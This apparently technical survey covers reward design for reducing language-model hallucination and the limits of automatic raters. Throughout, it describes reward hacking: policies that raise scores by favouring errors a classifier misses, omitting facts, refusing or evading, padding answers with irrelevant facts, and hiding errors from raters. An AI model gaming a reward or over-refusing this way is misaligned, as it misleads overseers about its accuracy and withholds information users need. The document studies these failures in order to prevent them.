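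Gemini's web searches reached the policy only as scores. A probe has too few parameters to store many facts, so it can use only what Gemma already represents, such as the difference between a recalled date and a guessed one. That signal is all the policy needs to retract a claim, but to correct one it has to supply the right fact from its own memory. Repairs had a large effect on later text, which also suggests that the model can often avoid errors once something has prompted it to write more carefully.

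Scoring a repair with the probes costs about a ninetieth as much as getting a verdict from Gemini with web search. Similarly, the reward models of Kang and colleagues were trained on FActScore labels, and the truthfulness model in KLCF was trained on Wikipedia checks. In all three cases, an expensive checker labels a limited set of examples and a cheap classifier learns to imitate it.

### Claims the checker can't verify

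A classifier trained on machine-made labels can average out random mistakes in the labels if it has enough examples, but it learns the systematic ones. True claims that are hard to confirm are the most likely source of systematic mistakes. If a checker often rejects true claims about obscure people because Wikipedia has little about them, a classifier can learn to treat obscurity as a sign of falsehood. The policy would then earn reward for leaving out facts it would have stated correctly.

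The methods differ in how they treat claims they can't verify. FActScore gives credit only for claims that Wikipedia supports, so Tian and colleagues worked only with people and medical conditions that have their own Wikipedia pages. RLFH labels unverifiable statements as vague and penalises them. For Qwen, the penalty is about 60% of that for wrong statements. KLCF trains its truthfulness model only on supported and refuted claims, leaving out those for which the verifier found too little evidence. This avoids teaching the truthfulness model that the omitted claims are false, but it must still score similar claims during the language model's training, without having seen labelled examples of them.

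Human annotators also have to decide how to treat a detail that is missing from the source, but an automatic checker makes that decision thousands of times without anyone reviewing the individual cases. The effect may be small if the policy will answer questions about well-known subjects. If it will answer questions about a company's internal documents or a specialised branch of medicine, checking against Wikipedia would leave many true claims unconfirmed, and a reward based on those checks could teach the policy to avoid facts its users need.

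## How models raise the reward without becoming more accurate

Suppose a hallucination classifier gives only three scores. Clean answers make up 80% of the reference model's output and score 0.90. Another 18% of answers contain errors that the classifier catches, and these score 0.05. The last 2% contain errors that it misses, and these score 0.99. On this output, the classifier is right 98% of the time and has an ROC AUC of 0.90.

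The optimal policy multiplies each answer's weight by exp(r/β), so the weight of an answer with a missed error grows by a factor of exp(0.09/β) relative to that of a clean answer. That factor is 2.5 at β = 0.1 and 8,103 at β = 0.01.

| β | Caught errors | Missed errors | All hallucinated answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no tuning | 18% | 2% | 20% | 0.749 |
| 1 | 8.6% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 0.829 |
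| 0.2 | 0.3% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 0.901 |
| 0.1 | under 0.01% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.905 |
| 0.05 | none | 13.1% | 13.1% | 0.912 |
| 0.02 | none | 69.2% | 69.2% | 0.962 |
| 0.01 | none | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.990 |

Hallucination falls at first because the errors the classifier catches disappear. By β = 0.2 almost none of these are left, and the policy can then raise its score only by replacing error-free answers with errors the classifier misses. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would think the model was steadily improving.

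A better classifier delays this but doesn't prevent it. If missed errors were twenty times rarer, at 0.1% of answers, the ROC AUC would be 0.995, but missed errors would still make up 91% of answers at β = 0.01. Best-of-n has the same weakness. With missed errors at the original 2%, hallucination falls to 6.5% with three samples, then climbs to 28% with 16 and 73% with 64. The problem can be milder with real classifiers. Gunjal and colleagues got better image descriptions from 64 samples than from 16, so missed errors can't have outscored accurate descriptions as consistently in their experiment.

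The classifier fails because tuning changes the mix of answers, and its accuracy was measured on the old mix. In the example, the same classifier is correct on 98% of the reference model's answers, 94% of the tuned policy's at β = 0.1 and 0.5% at β = 0.01. Tuning can also amplify errors that no annotator has seen. If the reference model makes an error once in 10,000 answers and that error scores 0.99, at β = 0.01 it becomes about as common as all the clean answers together. A labelled sample of 1,000 answers from the reference model would contain no example of it about 90% of the time.

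### Saying less

A policy can also exploit a classifier that makes no mistakes. Liu and colleagues' policy did so by copying its list of arguments verbatim. Leaving things out is even easier, and it makes an answer more likely to be fully supported without making any claim more reliable. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with 14 claims is fully supported 49% of the time and an answer with five claims 77% of the time.

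*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of this kind for long answers. The reward was 1 if a judge found every claim supported and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for answers that gave little information. That deduction is too small to change the incentive in the example, because the five-claim answer would still earn 0.57 on average after the full deduction, compared with 0.49 for the longer answer.

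The results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, show what the policy lost. Each count of supported claims below is the reported number of claims multiplied by the reported share that was supported.

| Test | Answers with no unsupported claim | Unsupported claims per answer | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding (source supplied) | 47% → 79% | 1.4 → 0.3 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| LongFact (no source) | 38% → 73% | 2.3 → 0.4 | 20.3 → 14.3 |
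| FActScore biographies (no source) | 5% → 44% | 11.8 → 1.9 | 4.8 → 6.1 |

On FACTS Grounding, the policy dropped about three supported claims for each unsupported one. The biographies improved on both counts, but the 44% is misleading. Human readers found that the tuned model refused about 30% of these requests, and the scoring counts an answer with no claims as correct. Refusals could therefore account for 30 of the 44 percentage points, in which case about one in five of the biographies it did write would be fully supported.

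### Drifting off the question

Rewarding the number of supported claims would discourage short answers, but a policy can raise that number by adding facts that don't answer the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) saw this in an early experiment in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. When they asked who Leon Wildes was, their model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

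They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering, first with supervised tuning and then with GRPO. An automatic fact checker called VeriScore split each answer into claims and checked them against web search results. If F of T claims are supported, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · [1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0]

The three terms stand for precision, detail and relevance. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The last column is based on GPT-4o's comparison of each answer with the original model's.

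| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

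The precision reward on its own did not shorten the answers. One reason may be the 1 added to T, which means that an answer with a single claim scores only 0.5 even if the claim is correct, while an answer with 24 claims, all correct, scores 0.96. Adding the detail term gave the highest precision, but GPT-4o judged those answers the worst. Chen and colleagues found that the policy had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. The relevance term corrected this, but it reduced the number of supported claims by about nine and precision by six points.

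The paper presents a reward with three terms, but its main model sets λ to 0, which removes the detail term. Training on precision and relevance alone raised the model's precision by 23.1 points and its supported claims by 23%. The paper also tests a model tuned with DPO on pairs ranked by precision. That model reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the main model, but GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

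Some drift may remain in the main model. On Factory-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, its precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8% and its supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer. Despite the increase in supported claims, this was the only set on which GPT-4o preferred the tuned model's answers less than half the time. Many of the new facts may have been irrelevant. Chen and colleagues did not check the answers by hand because they considered it too expensive.

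### Rewarding coverage

A judge that compares whole answers doesn't identify what an answer leaves out. In *From Refuse to Richness*, a follow-up to their 2025 study, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave every question a rubric of up to 25 points that a good answer should cover. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each drafted a rubric, and another model merged the two. The coverage score C is 0.8 times the share of required points that the answer covers. If the answer covers all of them, optional points can raise C by up to 0.2.

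The support score G is 1 if every factual sentence is supported and 0 otherwise. One of the rewards tested was 0.5G + 0.5C. If a question has five required points, covering each one adds 0.08 to this reward, while the first unsupported sentence lowers it by 0.5. Covering another point therefore raises the expected reward as long as it reduces the chance of a fully supported answer by less than 16 percentage points. If the reward is G alone, any reduction in that chance lowers the expected reward.

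The next table covers FACTS Grounding, where the model answers from a supplied document. Each cell shows the share of fully supported answers, rubric coverage and the number of factual sentences, averaged over two automatic judges.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 44% / 60% / 9.5 | 37% / 62% / 18.4 |
| Support | 81% / 43% / 4.6 | 76% / 42% / 7.4 |
| Support, detail and relevance | 71% / 55% / 8.9 | 65% / 32% / 7.5 |
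| Support and coverage | 61% / 72% / 13.8 | 78% / 73% / 16.5 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 58% / 75% / 15.4 | 77% / 70% / 13.7 |
| Coverage | 25% / 85% / 28.4 | 29% / 86% / 32.2 |

When support was the only reward, both models became more reliable by leaving out much of what the question required. They would probably have left out even more without a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. The researchers added this penalty because the DeepSeek model's answers shrank sharply within a few training steps in early runs.

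The paper describes a stable trade-off between support and coverage, which holds for Qwen but not for the DeepSeek model. On this test, adding coverage to the reward raised the DeepSeek model's coverage from 42% to 73%, and its support was also slightly higher.

The low support scores in the bottom row also exaggerate how unreliable these long answers became. If sentences err independently, Qwen's support score of 44% before tuning implies that about 92% of its sentences were supported. The figure is 96% after training on support alone, 95% on coverage alone and 96% on the two combined. This calculation is rough, but it agrees with the paper's training curves, in which the share of supported claims changed much less than the share of fully supported answers.

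The coverage figures favour the models trained on coverage because the same kind of rubric was used for training and testing. Two other tests avoid this problem. On CL-bench, which has its own checklists, Qwen's score fell from 12.6% to 9.0% when the reward measured only support, but rose from 12.6% to 13.6% when it also measured coverage and relevance. In creative writing, Qwen's win rate against a fixed competitor fell from 20.8% to 10.8% with the support-only reward and rose from 20.8% to 29.2% with the combined reward.

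A rubric written by stronger models can require facts that the policy hasn't learned, which rewards guessing when no source is supplied. Li and colleagues limited that risk in KLCF by building checklists only from verified claims that the base model had already made.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Short factual answers are simpler to score, because each one is correct, wrong or an abstention. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two rewards for them. The binary reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so a guess never scores lower than "I don't know". The three-valued reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, its average reward for answering is then 2p − 1, so answering is better than abstaining only if p is above 50%.

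GRPO approximates this rule without estimating p, because an abstention scores above its group's average exactly when the group contains more wrong answers than correct ones.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG and three other sets. These are the average percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| | Without retrieved documents | With retrieved documents |
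|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 |
| Binary reward | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |

Without documents, the three-valued reward mainly turned wrong answers into abstentions and reduced correct answers by about one point. With documents, the policy also answered more questions correctly than before tuning, though fewer than with the binary reward.

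They then varied the reward for abstaining on CRAG, with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering is worthwhile above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it again cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1 points. About 63% of the answers lost in the second step were therefore correct, which is within the 50% to 75% range expected from the thresholds.

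Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 gives the best balance, but they measure balance as correct answers minus wrong ones, which is also the reward in the middle row. If a user valued an abstention half as much as a correct answer, the bottom row would score highest, with 51.6 points against 49.2.

### When training on final answers raises hallucination

Reinforcement learning with the binary reward can also make hallucination worse. Without documents, the untuned Llama model abstained on 14.8% of questions. After training, it answered every question, which raised the share of correct answers by 4.6 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 10.2. With documents, the same reward lowered the share of wrong answers because the model learned to find many more of the answers in the text.

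*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* reports a similar loss of caution on math problems that cannot be solved because information is missing or ambiguous. Standard reinforcement learning could reduce models' refusal rate on these problems by more than 80%. When unsolvable problems made up 10% of the training data, models regained much of their tendency to refuse them and lost little accuracy on solvable problems.

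Work by other groups supports both findings. The binary run in TruthRL (2026) shows the loss of abstention on factual questions. Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the repair with the same collection of unsolvable problems, which made up a quarter of their maths questions. Training raised the share of unsolvable test problems that Qwen3-4B recognised from 5.5% to 74.2%. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition stayed at 62.5%, and its score on the 2025 edition fell only from 50.0% to 47.5%, so it had not simply begun to refuse difficult problems. The training also included other data and rewards, which may account for some of the improvement.

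Li and Ng (2025) claim more broadly, in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, that training on final answers increases hallucination in reasoning models generally. DeepSeek-R1 answered 45.2% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 53.0% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Chen and colleagues also found that R1 was less precise in long answers, at 44.7% compared with 55.0% for V3. But several of the largest gaps Li and Ng report involve small models that learned to reason through supervised training on R1's output and had no reinforcement learning of their own. Even R1 and V3 differ in more than one stage of training. The comparison of two rewards in TruthRL is better evidence because only the reward changed.

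Li and Ng propose three mechanisms, starting from a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise:

- If correct answers are rare, most samples teach the policy nothing and a few cause large updates. With probability p of a correct answer, the noise in an update is √((1 − p)/p) times its average size, or about ten times at p = 1%.
- The policy has to keep trying varied answers in order to find correct ones, and many of these will be false.
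- A policy that always gives the same wrong answer always earns 0, so it gets no signal to change.

The first and third explain why errors might persist, but only the second could explain why a model would make more errors than before training. The loss of abstention follows directly from a reward that scores "I don't know" no higher than a wrong guess, so none of the three is needed to explain it.

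The proposed fix, FSPO, also scores the reasoning that leads to the answer. A verifier compares each sentence of the reasoning with evidence from Wikipedia and gives +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. Training then makes a contradicted sentence less likely even when the final answer was correct, and a supported sentence more likely even when the final answer was wrong.

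After FSPO, Qwen2.5-7B's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. An evasive reply can count as truthful on that test, and Li and Ng don't report how informative the answers were. The model's accuracy on HaluEval rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. Evasion can't help there because the model has to choose the correct one of two supplied answers, but recognising a false answer is a different skill from not writing one. The fairest evidence that the sentence scores helped is that FSPO stayed ahead of ordinary GRPO on the same data throughout training.

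In 2025 experiments, Wang and colleagues had a judge verify every claim in the model's reasoning. Results improved on FACTS Grounding but got worse on LongFact, possibly because the judge counted tentative steps as false claims even though the model later corrected them.

### Training a generator against the detector

The errors that the classifier misses in the opening calculation would do less harm if it had learned from examples of them. *Hallucination Self-Play* generates such examples automatically, using a detector and a generator built from the same base model. The generator reads a question and some passages, then writes a plausible answer that contradicts the passages or adds information not in them. The detector judges this answer ten times, and the generator's reward is the share of judgments that miss the hallucination. If all ten miss it, the reward is 0, because the detector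 could learn little from that answer. The researchers then freeze the generator and train the detector on a mix of the generator's answers and faithful ones before starting another round.

The generator can earn the reward by writing a faithful answer. The detector is right not to flag it, but the reward counts this as a missed hallucination. The researchers therefore allow a reward only if the known correct answer is absent or the text names something that appears in neither the question nor the passages. The generator then began to refuse or give empty answers, which pass the first check, so the researchers added a penalty of −1 for such replies.

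They tested the safeguards on 500 held-out questions and read ten of the generated answers for each version:

| Version | Really hallucinated, out of 10 | Average reward | Answers with a positive reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 9 | 0.288 | 91 |
| No penalty for empty answers | 7 | 0.333 | 277 |
| No check for hallucination | 0 | 1.000 | 500 |
| Neither | 0 | 1.000 | 500 |

The version with the highest reward produced no hallucinations at all in the sample, and a detector trained on its output would have learned to flag correct answers. Ten answers are enough to tell 0 from 9, though not 7 from 9. (With ten attempts, the reward as the paper defines it can't exceed 0.9, so the bottom two versions seem to have used a slightly different formula.)

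The generator has to keep changing for the detector to keep improving. The supervised detector had an average F1 score of 82.5 on 11 detection tasks. Two rounds against an evolving generator raised this to 83.8 and then 84.4. With a fixed generator, the score rose to 83.3 in the first round and fell to 73.6 in the second.

On RAGTruth, one round raised the average recall of a supervised 7-billion-parameter detector from 77.4% to 80.1% without lowering its precision. The detector still missed about a fifth of the hallucinated responses. A policy tuned against it could learn to favour the responses it misses, though the study did not tune one. The generator's errors are artificial, so developers would still need to label samples from the policy as it changes.

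### Telling ignorance from evasion

A good reward should arguably make a model say less and abstain more when it knows little, and some of the results support this. Before training, Qwen3-4B was right in fewer than 4% of its attempts at SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Wang and colleagues' training cut its wrong answers from 70.6% to 13.0%, while its correct answers fell only from 2.7% to 1.8%. Few users would miss those guesses. On the CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the binary reward was wrong on nearly all of them.

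On questions that name the possible answers, such as which of two things is larger, the TruthRL model improved mostly by giving more correct answers, not by abstaining more. Its wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, while its abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%.

A low hallucination rate does not by itself show that a model abstains for good reasons. Wei and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, which uses supervised training to teach a model to say "I don't know" to questions it has failed in all of 256 attempts. They trained it on CRAG and tried it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

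| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| TruthRL | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

R-Tuning had the lowest hallucination rate and made the model almost useless for the task.

To separate ignorance from evasion, a reward has to take into account whether the model could have answered. If the model has a source, that depends on whether the source contains the answer. For example, a model that rewrites a supplied list of arguments has no good reason to leave one out. Without a source, the best available evidence is how often the model answers correctly over repeated attempts.

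Wei and colleagues tried giving a reward of +1 for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This did not help. The model answered wrongly 18.9% of the time on average, compared with 18.8% under the simple three-valued reward, and gave slightly fewer correct answers. They think the labels went out of date as the policy changed. The cut-off was also crude, since one lucky answer in 256 was enough to mark a question as known. Estimating the success rate from the current policy's samples would avoid both problems, and the group comparison in GRPO already does this roughly.

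Long answers need the same test for each thing the question asks for. *Hallucination Self-Play* gives the example of a question about the year a certain English chemist died. An answer that identifies him as William Crookes and describes his career, but gives no year, is evasive even though everything in it may be true. The rubrics in *From Refuse to Richness* would catch this, because they mark each point as covered or missing. But they would give the same mark to an answer that includes "I don't know the year", which is more useful because the reader can then look it up. A third mark for admitted gaps, worth more than an omission and less than the correct year, would reward the policy for disclosing them.

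A developer must still decide how sure the model should be before it answers. Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 for a correct short answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected reward when the model has more than a 10% chance of being right. TruthRL's threshold is 50%. For a 90% threshold, with abstentions at 0, the penalty for a wrong answer must be nine times the reward for a correct one. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, which differs between a quiz question and a question about a drug dose.

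## Whether automatic raters can measure the gain

Many of the hallucination rates in the experiments so far came from an automatic rater, a language model that judges outputs in place of a person. A rater can check thousands of answers cheaply, but it misses some hallucinations and flags some clean answers. Tuning a model can change how often the rater makes either mistake on its answers, so the measured rate can fall even if the tuned model hallucinates as much as before.

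### How a rater's errors distort a gain

Write θ for the true share of hallucinated answers, c for the share of those that the rater catches, and f for the share of clean answers that it wrongly flags. The rater then flags this share of all answers:

m = c · θ + f · (1 − θ)

Suppose the rater catches 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If the model hallucinates in 20% of its answers, the rater correctly flags 16% of all answers and wrongly flags 4%. The measured rate is 20%, which is right because the two kinds of error cancel. If tuning halves the true rate to 10%, the rater correctly flags 8% and wrongly flags 4.5%, so the measured rate falls only to 12.5%, which understates the gain.

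Now suppose that tuning leaves the true rate at 20% but makes the errors harder to spot, for instance because the model now gets a date wrong where it used to invent a whole event. If the rater catches only 50% of these errors, it flags 10% of answers correctly and 4% wrongly. The measured rate falls to 14% even though the true rate has not changed. A developer who rated 500 answers could not tell this result from the real halving, because chance can move a rate in this range by about 3 points either way.

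If the developer knows c and f, the Rogan–Gladen correction, a classical method for imperfect tests, solves the equation for the true rate:

θ = (m − f) / (c − f)

| | True rate | Hallucinations caught | Measured rate | Corrected with c = 80%, f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 20% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Tuning halves hallucination | 10% | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Tuning only hides the errors | 20% | 50% | 14% | 12% |

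The correction recovers the true rate in the second row. In the third row it makes the false gain larger, because it assumes the rater still catches 80% of hallucinations. If people label some of the tuned model's answers and find that the rater now catches 50%, the same formula gives (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.50 − 0.05), or 20%.

There is evidence that the catch rate can fall with tuning. The entailment classifier that Roit and colleagues used as a reward rejected 36.1% of summaries before tuning and 5.3% after the stronger of their two tuning runs. Human raters judged 72.7% of the untuned model's summaries and 43.4% of the tuned model's to be not fully supported. Even if every rejection was correct, the classifier caught at most 50% of the unsupported summaries before tuning and at most 12% afterwards. A correction that assumed a 50% catch rate and no false flags would have put the tuned model's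 rate at 11%, about a quarter of the rate human raters found. This is an extreme case because the model was tuned against the same classifier, but it means that developers can't assume a rater's error rates on the untuned model still hold after tuning.

### One verdict on the whole answer

The simplest rater reads an answer and returns a single verdict or score. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, GPT-4o-mini scores answers from 0 to 10, and a score below 5 counts as a hallucination. The prompt contains the question and the answer but no evidence, so the rater has to rely on what it learned in training. The prompt also includes an instruction not to be harsh. A score of 8 or 9 means mostly correct with minor inaccuracies, so a long answer with one invented date would probably not count as a hallucination. The resulting rate is closer to the share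 of bad answers than the share of answers that contain a hallucination.

A whole-answer rater also measures only what it is asked about. Liu and colleagues, for example, used a six-example prompt to check for added arguments but not missing ones.

Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, tested how many errors such verdicts miss. Their Google benchmark has 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that the model must answer from that document alone. An answer counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support. To choose their raters, they tried seven prompts with each of three models on about 400 answers that people had labelled. The published percentages are consistent with 62 of those answers being ungrounded and 344 grounded.

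The table compares the prompt that asked for a verdict on the whole response with each model's best prompt. The best prompt used a JSON format for Gemini and GPT-4o and a span-level format for Claude.

| Rater | Whole response: ungrounded answers caught | Whole response: grounded answers wrongly flagged | Best prompt: caught | Best prompt: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.4% | 6.7% | 54.8% | 11.3% |
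| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.8% | 4.1% | 43.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 1.2% | 67.7% | 17.2% |

With the whole-response prompt, Gemini flagged ungrounded answers barely more often than grounded ones, so its verdicts carried almost no information. GPT-4o's accuracy was 84.7%, the same as that of a rater that approved every answer. Even with the best prompts, the raters missed between a third and more than half of the ungrounded answers. These figures are uncertain by about 12 points because they rest on 62 answers, and somewhat optimistic because Jacovi and colleagues picked the best of seven prompts on the same answers.

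Whole-answer verdicts are much more reliable when the rater has little to check. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared a rater's labels with one human annotator's on short factual questions with known answers. The labels matched 98% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of question.

Another way to simplify the rater's task is to ask models about things that don't exist. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) uses more than 60,000 plausible made-up names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", after discarding any that appeared in a collection of over 2 trillion tokens of text. Any information a model gives about such a concept is a hallucination, so the rater only has to decide whether the model declined to answer. On 120 responses that four people also labelled, the rater agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with one another.

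The benchmark is so simple that a model could score perfectly by declining every question. Jung and Gonen found that models that often abstain on invented concepts also tend to abstain relatively often on real ones. If tuning lowers the rate on this benchmark, a developer would also have to test the model on real concepts before concluding that it had learned to recognise what it doesn't know.

### One verdict per claim

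Splitting an answer into claims makes each check small, and one error in a long answer lowers the score only slightly. FActScore, which several of the experiments above used as both reward and test, works this way. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) validated it by paying people to check biographies that three systems had written of 183 people against Wikipedia. The biographies contained 26 to 41 claims on average, and checking each biography cost about $4. Two annotators checked a tenth of the biographies and agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system.

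They then compared these human scores with several automatic versions. One used ChatGPT to check each claim against retrieved Wikipedia passages. Another used a small Llama model in the same way, but accepted a claim only if it also passed a second check based on how well Wikipedia text predicts the claim's words.

| Share of claims supported | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
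| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT as rater | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Llama with the second check | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

The paper's abstract reports an error of under 2% for the automatic score. This is the gap between the human and automatic averages with the best version of the score for each system, and no version was best for all three systems. Both raters in the table rank the systems correctly but are much less reliable on the size of the differences. The human score was 13.2 points higher for PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers, than for ChatGPT. The difference was 7.2 points with ChatGPT as the rater and 2.9 with the Llama version. Both raters, however, came within 2 points of the human figure of 15.8 for the rise from InstructGPT to ChatGPT.

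A rater may therefore measure one change well and another badly. PerplexityAI often copied text from its search results, so its biographies probably read differently from those the other two systems wrote without search. Tuning can also change a model's writing, and a developer doesn't know in advance how that will affect the rater's scores.

A rater can also get the average right while misjudging many individual claims. ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than the Llama version, but most of its mistakes were unsupported claims that it marked as supported, which inflated the total. The Llama version made more mistakes, but it erred both by accepting unsupported claims and by rejecting supported ones, and these errors largely cancelled out for two of the systems.

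*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a similar case with a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.4 gave the answers an average groundedness score of 1.667, and people gave them 1.632. But they agreed much less on individual answers, with a weighted kappa of only 0.40. Errors that cancel out for one model may not cancel out after it is tuned. In the opening calculation, the measured rate was exactly right before tuning and wrong afterwards.

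FActScore also does not penalize omissions. Min and colleagues cite a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but omits how she regained her place in the succession and became queen. The score excludes refusals, so a model can raise it by declining to write about people it knows little about. Writing shorter biographies would also raise the score, because in all three systems the claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims along with the score.

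The method assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, keeps these assumptions, which suit biographies better than most subjects. Even for biographies, checking claims against the source can produce errors. When Min and colleagues re-examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that annotators had marked as unsupported, three were annotation errors, typically because the fact was missing from the person's own Wikipedia page. One such fact was on the page of the newspaper he had worked for.

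### Search results and a target for length

The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE, 2024) checks answers against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. According to *HalluLens* (2025), it uses GPT-3.5 to split an answer into facts and check them. Search results cover more subjects and more recent events, but they can change from one month to the next. A developer who uses SAFE should therefore rate the answers from before and after tuning at the same time.

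SAFE reports F1@K, which adds a target for the number of supported facts, K. With S supported and N unsupported facts in an answer, it combines two quantities:

precision = S / (S + N)

recall = the smaller of S/K and 1

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. This discourages very short answers, but it can reward a model for adding false claims along with true ones. At K = 100, an answer with 40 supported and 10 unsupported facts has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.40 and a score of 0.53. An answer with 80 supported and 40 unsupported facts scores higher, at 0.73, because its recall rises to 0.80 while its precision falls only to 0.67. A rise in F1@K is therefore evidence of less hallucination only if precision also rises.

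*FactAlign* (2024) used F1@100 as its main measure of whether tuning had made long answers more factual. To save money, the researchers replaced SAFE's Google search with a search of Wikipedia, and they report that this made very little difference. Their counts of supported facts had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the original SAFE, but the correlation was weaker, at 0.82, for unsupported facts, which are the errors that tuning was supposed to reduce. Both figures compare one automatic rater with another, so they don't measure how well either agrees with people.

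### Panels of judges

Language models tend to favour their own outputs, so Jacovi and colleagues average the scores of three judges from different companies. If one judge's pass rate for its own company's model is 9 percentage points too high, the average rises by only 3 points.

Averaging the judges' scores does not remove errors they share. With the best prompts, the three judges on average caught 55.4% of ungrounded answers and wrongly flagged 11.2% of grounded ones. If a model's true rate of ungrounded answers fell from 20% to 10%, their average measurement would fall from 20.1% to 15.7%, a reduction of about a fifth instead of a half.

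Agreement among a panel of models isn't evidence that the panel is right, either. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, with three people. On a rubric about whether answers to cultural questions did the task well, agreement between models and people reached 88% of the agreement among people. On two more subjective rubrics, it reached only 58% and 66%. Judging whether a supplied document supports a claim is closer to the first rubric, at least when the annotators share a clear definition of support. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tried to improve judges by clarifying their rubrics without human labels. The judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with people.

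The FACTS panel also screens out evasive answers. If asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, a model might reply only that the company faced challenges that affected revenue. That answer is fully grounded but useless, so the judges disqualify it and the benchmark counts it as inaccurate. But the judges make only a yes/no decision on whether an answer sufficiently addresses the request, so a model that goes from ten relevant details to six could still pass every time.

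Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, later introduced a second version of the benchmark with improved judges and published results for models from several developers. These are some of the scores from December 2025, as percentages of answers that passed:

| Model | FACTS Grounding, version 2 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
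| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points lower than its predecessor. If the second version still counts evasive answers as inaccurate, the score can't show whether these drops came from more unsupported claims, more evasion or both. The margins of error are about 2 points for most models, much smaller than the errors the first version's judges made on single answers.

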